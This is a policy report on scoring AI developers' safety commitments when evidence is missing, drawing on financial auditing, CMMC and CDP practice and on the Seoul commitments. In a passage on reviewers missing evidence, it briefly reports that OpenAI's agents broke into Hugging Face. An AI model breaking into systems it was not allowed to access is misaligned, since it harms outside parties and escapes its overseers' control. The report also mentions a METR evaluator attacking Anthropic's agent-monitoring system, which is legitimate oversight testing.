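# How third-party reviewers should score AI developers' safety commitments when evidence is missing

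## The verdicts open to a reviewer, and why evidence goes missing

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do something about safety or security. Some are voluntary, like the eight that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023 and that nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Laws in the European Union and California now stand behind others. Third-party reviewers, meaning people or bodies outside the company, try to judge whether developers keep these promises. Their work is hardest with a closed developer, one that keeps its model weights and most evidence about its internal practices private. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them has the model.)

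One of the promises companies made in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and set up a robust programme for detecting insider threats. Suppose a company signed this and has since published nothing about how it does any of it. How should a reviewer score the promise?

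*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a zero in such cases, including to eleven of the sixteen signatories on every part of this promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, and instead looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

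Part of the difficulty is that "the company protects its weights" conflates four things. The first is the company's written promise. The second is its practice, meaning who can actually open the files on a given day. The third is the company's claim about its practice. For example, Wang and colleagues cite statements by OpenAI and Microsoft that each has a secure research environment and an access-control protocol. The fourth is the evidence for that claim, such as a permissions list, access logs, an interview with an engineer or the result of a test break-in.

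Published scores measure different items on that list, and readers can easily confuse them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what twelve companies promised in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Scores against the study's 65 criteria ranged from 8% to 34%, but they rate only the documents, and the study lists as a limitation that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Wang and colleagues asked about practice but accepted the company's own public documentation as proof, so their scores are closer to measuring what a company says than what it does. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and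 colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "verification" for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, and by that standard most public scorecards verify rather little.

### Four verdicts

A commitment is *met* when the evidence shows that the company kept it, and *unmet* when the evidence shows that the company broke it. For example, a permissions list that includes the whole sales department could show that a company broke its commitment to restrict access to model weights. The verdict is *not assessed* when the reviewer lacks the evidence to say whether the company kept the commitment. A commitment is *not applicable* when it does not concern the developer, such as a promise about marking AI-generated images when the company makes no image models.

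Many scoresheets offer fewer verdicts than this, and Wang and colleagues used only two. They gave a 1 when they found enough public documentation to show that the company had done what it promised, and a 0 when the documents fell short or they found none. A 0 can therefore mean either a proven failure or missing evidence. A 1 is also ambiguous, because companies with no audio or image models got one for the watermarking promises without having to do anything.

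A single promise can also need several verdicts. Wang and colleagues split the promise on model weights into cybersecurity practices, insider-threat detection and limits on access. If a company has shown how it limits access but has said nothing about insider threats, a reviewer would mark the access part as met and the insider-threat part as not assessed, which is more informative than a single mark for the whole promise. Each verdict needs a date too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

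### Who the reviewers are

Academics tend to have the least access. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer, since each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. (One could call that a weakness of the method just as easily.)

Campaign groups use a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, adds journalism, outside benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies, then gives all the evidence to a panel of seven experts, who assign the grades. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition returned the survey.

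Evaluators under agreement see confidential material on terms the company has signed. Until recently, they mostly tested models through an API, an interface for sending a model prompts and reading its replies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing reveals little about what goes on inside the company. It argues for embedded assessment, in which the evaluator usually works in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

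OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. How much they will see is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to staff outside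 the pre-approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but judges it short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

According to ITPro, the four assessments cover how models behave and how the company trains, tests and monitors them, but not how it protects the weights. Even though these assessors are on site, they would probably still have to write "not assessed" in the row on weight protection.

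Statutory auditors, the newest kind of reviewer, audit a company because a law requires it. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The developer still hires the auditor but cannot opt out of the audit.

### Six reasons for a blank

An empty row has a cause, and if the reviewer knew the cause, the right verdict would usually be obvious.

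| What happened | Verdict, if the reviewer knew |
|---|---|
| The company did not do it | Unmet |
| The company did it and kept no record | Met, unless record-keeping was part of the promise |
| The company has records of doing it and has not published them | Met, unless the promise was to publish |
| The reviewer asked for the evidence and the company refused | Not assessed |
| The reviewer did not look, or missed it | Not assessed |
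| Nobody yet knows how to measure it | Not assessed, for every company |

Companies rarely say publicly that they have no insider-threat programme. Proof that a company did nothing usually comes from elsewhere, such as a leak, a lawsuit or an incident. A reviewer who reads only the company's own documents, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore hardly ever prove that a promise was not met.

A small team could easily follow a practice without recording it. Six engineers may have access to the weights because everybody knows that only those six need it, though nobody wrote this down. An evaluator who can interview the engineers and check the permissions could reasonably write "met". The same reasoning doesn't apply to the other half of the promise, the programme for detecting insider threats. Such a programme could hardly detect anything without logs, so missing records would be evidence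 of failure.

Companies can have decent reasons for withholding records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing a company's defences may weaken them, and that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has shared with governments or other firms. Anthropic similarly says that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting was a promise to publish, so a company that stays silent breaks that commitment but does not thereby break the one to guard model weights.

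Confidential access removes this obstacle for a reviewer, but it may remain for the public. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An evaluator in that position could reach a sound verdict but be unable to show readers why they should believe it.

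Refusal differs from the other causes of missing evidence because the reviewer knows it happened. Auditors call it a scope limitation, meaning a restriction, imposed by the company or by circumstances, that keeps a reviewer from evidence it needs. In financial auditing, a serious enough limitation leads to a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that the auditor could not get enough evidence to give one. The verdict on the commitment is still "not assessed", because a company may decline to show good records as well as bad ones, but the report should mention the refusal. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant any request unless they have a specific reason not to, and tell the evaluator the reason. Transluce has undertaken to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*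 (2026) describes a comparable right to explain the limits of its work in public, and the open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than a hundred signatories, treats openness about access as a condition of credibility. An unanswered survey is a weaker signal than an explicit refusal. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which could mean that they were reluctant to answer or just busy.

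Sometimes evidence is missing because the reviewer failed to find it. Wang and colleagues mention that companies bury important documents several layers deep on their websites, and take others down. More access does not solve this, and may make it worse by producing more material than anyone can read. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also could not query the model involved.

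Other promises cannot yet be tested, so a reviewer could have every relevant document and still not know how to score them. One reason is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in *Scientific American*. Another is vague wording. The White House text calls for a "robust" programme but gives no test of robustness, and Stelling and colleagues found risk thresholds that depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

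An outsider usually can't tell which of these causes applies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. So the entry for the silent company's weights should be "not assessed", with a note of where the reviewer looked, what they asked for and what the company answered.

### From verdicts to a score

Readers want a score, and the score depends on how the reviewer treats commitments that could not be assessed. Let $M$, $U$ and $N$ be the numbers of applicable commitments that are met, unmet and not assessed. Suppose a company has ten applicable commitments, of which a reviewer finds 4 met and 2 unmet and cannot assess the other 4.

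| Measure | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring missing evidence as zero | $M/(M+U+N)$ | 4/10 = 40% |
| Leaving missing evidence out | $M/(M+U)$ | 4/6 = 67% |
| Score range | $M/(M+U+N)$ to $(M+N)/(M+U+N)$ | 40% to 80% |
| Coverage | $(M+U)/(M+U+N)$ | 6/10 = 60% |

To calculate the score range, a reviewer counts every unassessed item as unmet for the lower end and as met for the upper end. A reviewer who scores missing evidence as zero gets the lower end, and so reports the worst case as if it were the finding. The width of the range is always 100% minus the coverage, so here it is 40 points.

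Leaving missing evidence out carries an assumption of its own, which is that the company kept its unseen promises at the same rate as the seen ones. Two thirds of the four unseen items is about 2.7. Add the 4 that were met and the total is 6.7 out of ten, or 67% again. That would be a fair guess if evidence went missing at random, but companies choose what to disclose. Suppose this one takes down the two documents that exposed its failures. The reviewer now has 4 met, none unmet and 6 not assessed, and the score with missing evidence left out jumps from 67% to 100% although nothing about the company's conduct has changed. Coverage drops to 40%, which is the only warning a reader would get. (A company that discloses nothing at all has no score under this rule, since the formula becomes zero divided by zero.)

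If missing evidence scores zero, the company gets 40% however many failures it hides, so hiding them gains it nothing. But a company with 4 promises met and 6 proven breaches would also get 40%, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell that company from the silent one.

A reviewer who counts commitments that are not applicable as met inflates the score. Two such items would raise the invented company's score from 4/10 (40%) to 6/12 (50%). If some commitments matter more than others, the reviewer can use weights instead of counts in the same formulas, provided the weights are public. Stelling and colleagues assign weights to their criteria. The Future of Life Institute lets its panellists decide the weighting within each domain and keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a score range for its index.

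Coverage can also mislead, because it depends on the list the reviewer starts from. The Future of Life Institute designed its indicators around what companies disclose. An index built that way can report on nearly every item it lists, and the protection of model weights doesn't count as a gap because it isn't on the list. Coverage is informative only if the reviewer measures it across every commitment that applies to the company, including those that seemed impossible to assess from the start.

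## How accountants, defence security assessors and climate raters treat missing evidence

Accountants, the assessors who check US defence contractors' cybersecurity, and CDP, a nonprofit that grades companies on their environmental reporting, all have written rules for missing records. An auditor may decline to give an opinion. A security assessor marks the requirement as not met. CDP gives an F, but explains that the F does not mean the company treats the environment badly. The rules differ mostly because people use the results for different purposes.

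### Financial audits

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. A "clean" opinion means the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the statements contain no material misstatement, which is an error or omission big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the statements. In many countries, the rules for every other kind of opinion come from *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 3105*, a similar standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

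ISA 705 requires the auditor to decide whether they have found a misstatement or have only failed to get the evidence that would reveal one, and whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the financial statements, a single part that makes up a substantial proportion of them, or a disclosure that readers need to understand the rest.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
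|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a retailer keeps its stock in twelve warehouses. If the auditor finds that one warehouse holds much less than the accounts claim, the opinion is qualified, meaning that the accounts are fair except for that warehouse. If the auditor can't get into that warehouse, the opinion is also qualified. If all twelve hold much less than the accounts claim, the opinion is adverse, meaning that the accounts as a whole are wrong. If the auditor can't get into any of them, the result is a disclaimer, meaning that the auditor gives no opinion.

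Auditors can issue a qualified opinion either because they found an error or because they lacked evidence, and the wording shows which. An auditor who found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, and one who lacked evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. The PCAOB also bars American auditors from writing "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that phrase describes only the auditor's difficulties, and the reader needs to know what might be wrong with the numbers.

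An adverse opinion requires as much evidence as a clean one. An auditor who only suspects that the accounts are wrong cannot issue one, however uncooperative the company has been. The PCAOB also bars an auditor who knows that the accounts are wrong from disclaiming an opinion instead. Under both standards, an auditor who disclaims an opinion must still report any other serious problems they know of, so a company can't hide a proven error by withholding other evidence.

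Both standards treat a company's failure to disclose something the accounting rules require as a misstatement rather than as missing evidence. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that declines to present a statement of cash flows. The auditor would ordinarily qualify the opinion, even without knowing what the cash flows were.

Evidence can also be missing because the event hasn't happened yet. If a company faces a lawsuit that goes to trial next year, no auditor can have evidence of the outcome, and under AS 3105 this alone is no reason to withhold a clean opinion. The auditor asks whether management's estimate fits the evidence that is, or should be, available now. But if the company once had letters relevant to the case and destroyed them under its own policy, the auditor has a scope limitation.

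### When management blocks the auditor

ISA 705 lists three sources of scope limitation. The first is circumstances beyond the company's control, such as a fire that destroys the records or a government that seizes them. The second is the nature or timing of the audit. For example, a company may appoint its auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. The third is management, which might forbid the auditor to watch the count or to ask customers directly what they owe.

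Being unable to carry out one particular check does not amount to a scope limitation if another check would supply the evidence. When management imposes a restriction serious enough to threaten a clean opinion, the IAASB requires the auditor to take these steps:

1. Ask management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, tell the people who oversee it, usually the board, and look for another way to get the evidence.
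3. If there is no other way, and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, give a qualified opinion.
4. If the possible errors are also pervasive, resign from the audit where the law allows and it is practicable. Otherwise, disclaim an opinion.

Before resigning, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements already found that would have changed the opinion. The auditor may also have a duty to explain the resignation to regulators or shareholders. Under the PCAOB's rule, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

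So a refusal doesn't turn into a finding that the accounts are false. The IAASB notes that it may change the auditor's assessment of the risk of fraud and their decision about whether to keep the client. An auditor who becomes more suspicious does more checking or resigns, but never goes directly to an adverse opinion.

A disclaimer must also follow a strict form. Auditors write that they were "engaged to audit" the statements, because saying they audited them would be untrue. They may not soften the disclaimer by saying that individual items in the accounts are fine. The PCAOB goes further and tells auditors not to list the procedures they carried out, because a long list might make readers forget that the auditor gave no opinion.

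### The Pentagon's nine disclaimers

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) is probably the world's most prominent recipient of audit disclaimers. The law has required a full audit every year since fiscal 2018, and all nine have ended in a disclaimer, most recently on 16 November 2026 for fiscal 2026.

The Pentagon has failed to get a clean audit opinion, but its auditors have not concluded that its accounts as a whole are false. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* explains that the auditors lacked the evidence to judge the accounts and that this is not a finding of fraud. Newspapers are usually less careful and report the result as a failure, as in The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026).

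The fullest public explanation, *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), covers the year before. It comes from the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), and reports that more than 1,600 auditors worked on the fiscal 2025 audit. The department reported $4.7 trillion in assets but could not support many of the figures. In the last two quarters of the year, it made more than $859 billion of accounting adjustments without proper documentation. It also could not produce a complete list of its transactions. This is a serious gap because auditors work by sampling, and they can learn little about missing transactions from a sample of an incomplete list.

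This can happen even when nobody has refused anything. Many of the department's systems are old or don't follow federal accounting standards, and some property never entered the records. The auditors can't resign in protest, since federal law requires the audit. They issued 2,485 findings for fiscal 2025, including 622 that dated from 2018 and had recurred every year since.

The audit also illustrates the rule that a disclaimer must not hide known errors. The DoW OIG's page *DoW Financial Statement Audit* lists 26 serious weaknesses. For most of them, the inspector general writes that the accounts "may" be misstated or that the risk of error is higher. But the inspector general concluded that the statements were materially misstated in the case of the F-35 fighter programme, because the department left out the programme's assets when it could not get reliable data on them. In this report's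 terms, the F-35 entry is "unmet" and much of the rest is "not assessed".

The audit covers many smaller entities, such as the Army's general fund, that have their own accounts and get their own opinions. In fiscal 2025, there were 22 of these on the unclassified side. Eleven got clean opinions, one got a qualified opinion, nine got disclaimers, and one, midway through a two-year audit, got no opinion. Auditors therefore reached a verdict on 12 of the 22, a coverage of 55%. Coverage was much lower when weighted by money. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the entities with disclaimers held at least 64% of the department's budgetary resources, so coverage by that measure was at most 36%.

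Reports of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 audit results differ. Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, told Reuters that 14 of 25 entities had passed and that they held 56% of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense, gives 12 clean opinions, with four more expected by February 2027. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026) reports that the 56% includes opinions the department expects in January and February, which partly explains the difference. The department was open about counting some unfinished audits as passes, but a reader who sees only the headline figure would not know that it is partly a forecast.

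Nine disclaimers have had fairly mild consequences. Congress has set a deadline of 31 December 2028 for a clean opinion, and the gaps are one of three main reasons the GAO cannot give an opinion on the whole federal government's accounts. But Khan also reports that the president requested $1.5 trillion for the department for fiscal 2027, up 44% on the year before. A listed company would suffer far more, because US securities regulators generally do not accept accounts that carry a disclaimer.

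To meet the deadline, the department wants auditors to work differently. Until now, they mostly tested its internal controls, the routine checks meant to keep the records accurate. If the controls work, an auditor can trust the records and count only a small sample of the tanks. From fiscal 2026, auditors are to check the largest balances directly by visiting bases around the world and counting what is there. The Marine Corps got a clean opinion for fiscal 2023 this way despite several serious weaknesses in its controls. Khan worries that the department will put off repairing its controls for at least two years. It could then prove that its accounts were accurate on one day in 2028 but still be unable to keep them that way.

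### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

The department is much stricter when its contractors are the ones missing evidence. They often hold information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of weapon parts, and for years they largely vouched for their own security. A 2024 rule, 32 CFR Part 170, set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they can win a contract.

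At Level 2, the middle of three levels, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-171A (2018), divides these into 320 objectives that an assessor can check by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing systems.

Each requirement then gets one of three findings. It is MET if evidence shows that the contractor satisfies every applicable objective, and drafts or unapproved policies don't count as evidence. It is NOT MET if even one applicable objective is not satisfied. It is NOT APPLICABLE if it doesn't concern the contractor, for example a rule about public websites when the contractor has none. There is no finding for "could not tell", so a requirement without evidence ends up as NOT MET.

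NIST SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing the security of federal systems, allows two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second covers both flaws that the assessor found and cases in which the assessor could not get enough information. The assessor has to give the reason in the report. Likewise, a CMMC assessor has to record why the evidence for a NOT MET objective fell short. A reader of the full report could therefore tell a flaw from missing information, even though both get the same label.

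A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement that is NOT MET, depending on how much damage the gap could do. Because most deductions are more than one point, a contractor that fails every requirement scores −203.

Requirement 3.1.1 is to limit access to a system to authorised users, programs and devices. Of the requirements in the list, it is the most similar to the AI companies' promise to limit access to model weights. SP 800-171A splits it into six objectives. Three require the contractor to have identified its authorised users, the programs acting for them and its authorised devices. The other three require it to limit system access to those users, programs and devices.

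Suppose a contractor proves five of these but has no evidence that it keeps unauthorised devices out, and the assessor hasn't found any such device on the network. The requirement is still NOT MET. It is worth 5 points, so the contractor scores 105 if it meets every other requirement. The score range described in the previous section would be 105 to 110, but CMMC reports only 105.

The contractor can then produce further evidence during the assessment or within ten business days afterwards, as long as the assessor has not yet delivered the final report, and the assessor can change the finding. If it has no further evidence, it doesn't get even a conditional certificate, although its 105 points are far above the 88 required. This is because a contractor may postpone only requirements worth a single point, with one exception for encryption, and for no more than 180 days. A contractor with 22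 one-point gaps could therefore score 88 and get a conditional certificate, if none of the gaps is on a short list of exclusions.

CMMC does have something like a disclaimer, for one document. Every contractor must have a system security plan, which describes the systems under assessment and how the contractor protects them. The plan carries no points, but if there isn't an up-to-date one, the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed because of incomplete information. This makes sense, because without the plan the assessor wouldn't know which computers to look at.

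A finding of NOT APPLICABLE deducts no points, so it has the same effect on the score as MET. This does less harm than it would on a public scorecard, because the department isn't ranking contractors. It only wants to know whether a gap remains in the systems that will hold its data.

### CDP's F

CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies questionnaires about climate change, forests and water on behalf of investors and large customers. CDP doesn't require companies to answer, although a supplier may find it hard to refuse a big customer. It grades the answers from D− to A, with D grades for disclosing information, C grades for awareness of how the company affects the environment, B grades for managing those effects and A grades for leadership. A company must do well enough at one level before it can earn points at the next.

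CDP gives an F, which is outside this scale, to companies that do not respond to its request for information or do not provide enough for it to evaluate them. According to its scoring guidance, an F does not indicate a failure in environmental stewardship. A company with tiny emissions gets an F if it ignores the questionnaire, even though a heavy polluter that fills it in honestly gets at least a D−.

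When a company submits CDP's questionnaire but leaves an applicable question blank, the blank earns no points, just like a poor answer. CDP keeps a separate category for companies that don't submit a response at all. It can justify scoring blanks as zero because it asks the company directly and the company can see how a blank will be scored. A researcher who searches a company's website for a document hasn't given the company that chance to respond.

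Even CDP's higher grades depend on what companies choose to report. CDP cautions that its score reflects the actions described in a company's response, so anything the company leaves out, good or bad, doesn't affect the score. An A is therefore weaker evidence than a clean audit opinion.

F is a poor choice of letter because readers will take it as the grade below a D, and many will never see CDP's explanation. It also doesn't distinguish between companies that refused, those that never replied and those that sent in too little information.

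### Who has to prove what

| | Financial audit | CMMC | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must supply evidence | Management, but the auditor needs enough to support any opinion | The contractor | The company |
| Result if it is missing | Qualified opinion or disclaimer | NOT MET | No points for a blank answer, F for a missing response |
| Does the result mean that the company did wrong? | No | Not necessarily | No, according to CDP |
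| What follows | Investors and lenders lose their assurance | The contractor may lose the contract | Investors and customers may apply pressure |

Readers use an auditor's opinion to decide whether to rely on a company's accounts. People who buy shares can lose money if the auditor gives a clean opinion on false accounts, and existing shareholders can lose money if the auditor gives an adverse opinion on true ones. The auditor therefore needs evidence to give either opinion, and gives neither without it.

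The Department of Defense has to decide whether to give a contractor sensitive files. It can usually hire another contractor if it wrongly rejects one, but if it wrongly trusts one, a foreign government may get the files, and that can't be undone. The contractor also knows its own network best and can show an assessor its records without publishing them. It is therefore reasonable to make the contractor prove its case and to disqualify it if it doesn't. A NOT MET finding is a good basis for withholding a contract, but a weaker basis for saying publicly that the contractor lets unauthorized people onto its network.

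CDP wants companies to answer, but it can't inspect them or withhold a contract. One of its few ways to pressure them is to give a bad-looking grade to those that don't answer.

### What carries over to AI developers

A reviewer of AI developers can adopt the auditors' vocabulary without anybody's permission. The company in the previous section showed how it limits access to its weights but disclosed nothing about insider threats. A reviewer could write that the company kept its promise to protect its weights, except for possible failures in detecting insider threats, on which it provided no records. Readers would then know what has been established and what might be wrong. Reviewers can also adopt the auditors' duty to report known failures. A reviewer who can't judge a company's security as a whole but knows that an outsider once copied its weights should report the theft.

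The steps for handling a refusal would suit evaluators who work under an agreement. They could ask the company to lift the restriction, take the matter to its board, look for other evidence, and then either publish a limited conclusion or withdraw. But withdrawing is a much weaker threat in AI, because a developer can generally carry on without a replacement if a voluntary evaluator withdraws, whereas a listed company whose auditor resigns has to find a new one, who will want to know what happened.

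Some of the auditors' rules fit AI reviews badly. After a disclaimer, auditors refuse to vouch for single items because the figures in financial statements depend on each other. An error in the stock figure, for example, also changes the profit. Safety commitments are more separable, so a reviewer who can't see how a company guards its weights can still confirm that it publishes its test results. The ban on listing the work done also seems wrong for AI. Readers of a financial audit can assume that the auditor followed a known standard, but readers of an AI review don't know what the reviewer did unless the reviewer tells them.

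If an AI company doesn't give its reviewer a complete list of the models it runs internally, though, that gap would affect nearly everything the reviewer scores. The Pentagon's auditors face the same problem without a complete list of its transactions. The reviewer could check ten models thoroughly and still not know whether there was an eleventh. For promises about all of a company's models, it would then be more honest for the reviewer to issue a disclaimer than to give a good score based on the ten.

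The Pentagon's change of method is also relevant to AI reviews. An evaluator who checks the permissions on a set of model weights learns who can open them that day, while evidence about how the company grants and removes permissions would stay useful for longer. A reviewer with only a few weeks inside a company would probably want some of both kinds of evidence.

CMMC's default is the hardest to transfer. It works because contractors know the 320 objectives in advance, can show their evidence in confidence, and get a chance to fill gaps before the result is final. Public scorecards of AI developers usually offer little of this. Wang and colleagues' zeros put the burden of proof on the company, as CMMC does, but a company could meet that burden only by publishing. AI developers' promises are also much vaguer than NIST's requirements. An assessor can determine whether a contractor has identified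 its authorised devices, but not whether an insider-threat programme is "robust".

A scorecard could still borrow the grace period by sending each company its draft findings and a list of the evidence that would change them. It could also borrow the requirement for a system security plan. If a developer has no document describing where its weights are and how it protects them, a reviewer could report that the assessment could not begin, which is more informative than a row of zeros.

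Of these reviewers, CDP is most like the public AI scorecards, because it also depends on companies that are free to ignore it. Its separate category for companies that do not respond would suit the four that did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey. The category would need a different label, such as "no response", because on a scorecard that already uses school grades an F would look like a judgment of the company's safety.

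## The Seoul commitments, where the promise was to publish

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, IBM, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows new names as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris.

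The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, and anyone can check online whether they did. The promise was simply to publish. If a reviewer searches properly and finds no framework, the verdict is therefore "unmet", just as auditors treat a missing cash flow statement as a failing in itself.

### What silence settles

Most of the other Seoul promises are harder to check. AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Some ask companies to "set out", "articulate" or "explain" something, which they can only do in a document. Others ask them to assess, invest or adhere, which happens inside the company.

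| What the companies promised | Verdict if a company has published nothing |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Unmet |
| To set out risk thresholds, safeguards and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold (II–IV) | Unmet |
| To explain what part outsiders play in checking their work (VIII) | Unmet |
| To be open about how they carry out the other promises, with exceptions (VII) | Unmet |
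| To assess a model's risks before deploying it (I) | Not assessed |
| To keep investing in risk management and to assign staff and resources to it (V and VI) | Not assessed |
| Not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (IV) | Not assessed |

Paragraph II contains both kinds of promise. Companies promise to set out the thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to monitor how close their models are to crossing them. Anyone can see whether a company has published thresholds. But if it hasn't reported how close its models are to them, it might be checking every week or not at all.

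The promise to stop, in the last row of the table, only takes effect when a model's risks get too high. For a company whose models have never come close to that level, the right verdict would be "not applicable", but an outsider can't identify those companies without seeing their test results.

Paragraph VII also lets companies withhold some information. They promise to be open with the public about how they implement the other commitments, unless the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society. A company can therefore leave a particular test result or security measure out of its reports without breaking the promise. It would find complete silence much harder to defend, because it would have to argue that every fact about its safety work is too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to share.

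In the same paragraph, companies agree that they should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments. So if a company says that something is too sensitive to publish, a reviewer can ask which trusted body has seen it. The reviewer may not get to read the material, but somebody can confirm a company's claim that its government has it. An admission that no trusted body has it would count against the company.

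*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to check companies against each paragraph of the commitments using public information. It did not evaluate paragraphs V and VI, which it labelled "Too meta to evaluate". That label is better than a zero because it shows that the obstacle was the wording of the promise, not anything a company did.

### Who published

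The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories, nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

Those ten included Mistral, xAI and Meta. Mistral had published no framework, and Meta had published a complete one. xAI had published a framework that an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, marks as a draft. Neither a draft nor a framework with parts missing therefore seems to have been enough for full marks on the tracker's compliance grade. The group planned to revise its grades as companies released or changed their policies, so a company could still improve its grade by publishing late.

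ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for digital technologies, condenses the tracker into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly complied and six that fell short. This makes the top six look better than they did in the tracker, where none of them scored above a B-. The Midas Project also found that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company. The tracker's letter grades combine whether a company published what it had promised with how good the result was. Reviewers can check publication directly, but they will disagree about quality, so a scorecard should report the two separately.

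Few companies have caught up since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025, which must have included xAI's draft, because the final version only came out in August. The count was still twelve in December. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, found that Mistral and Z.ai still hadn't published theirs, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

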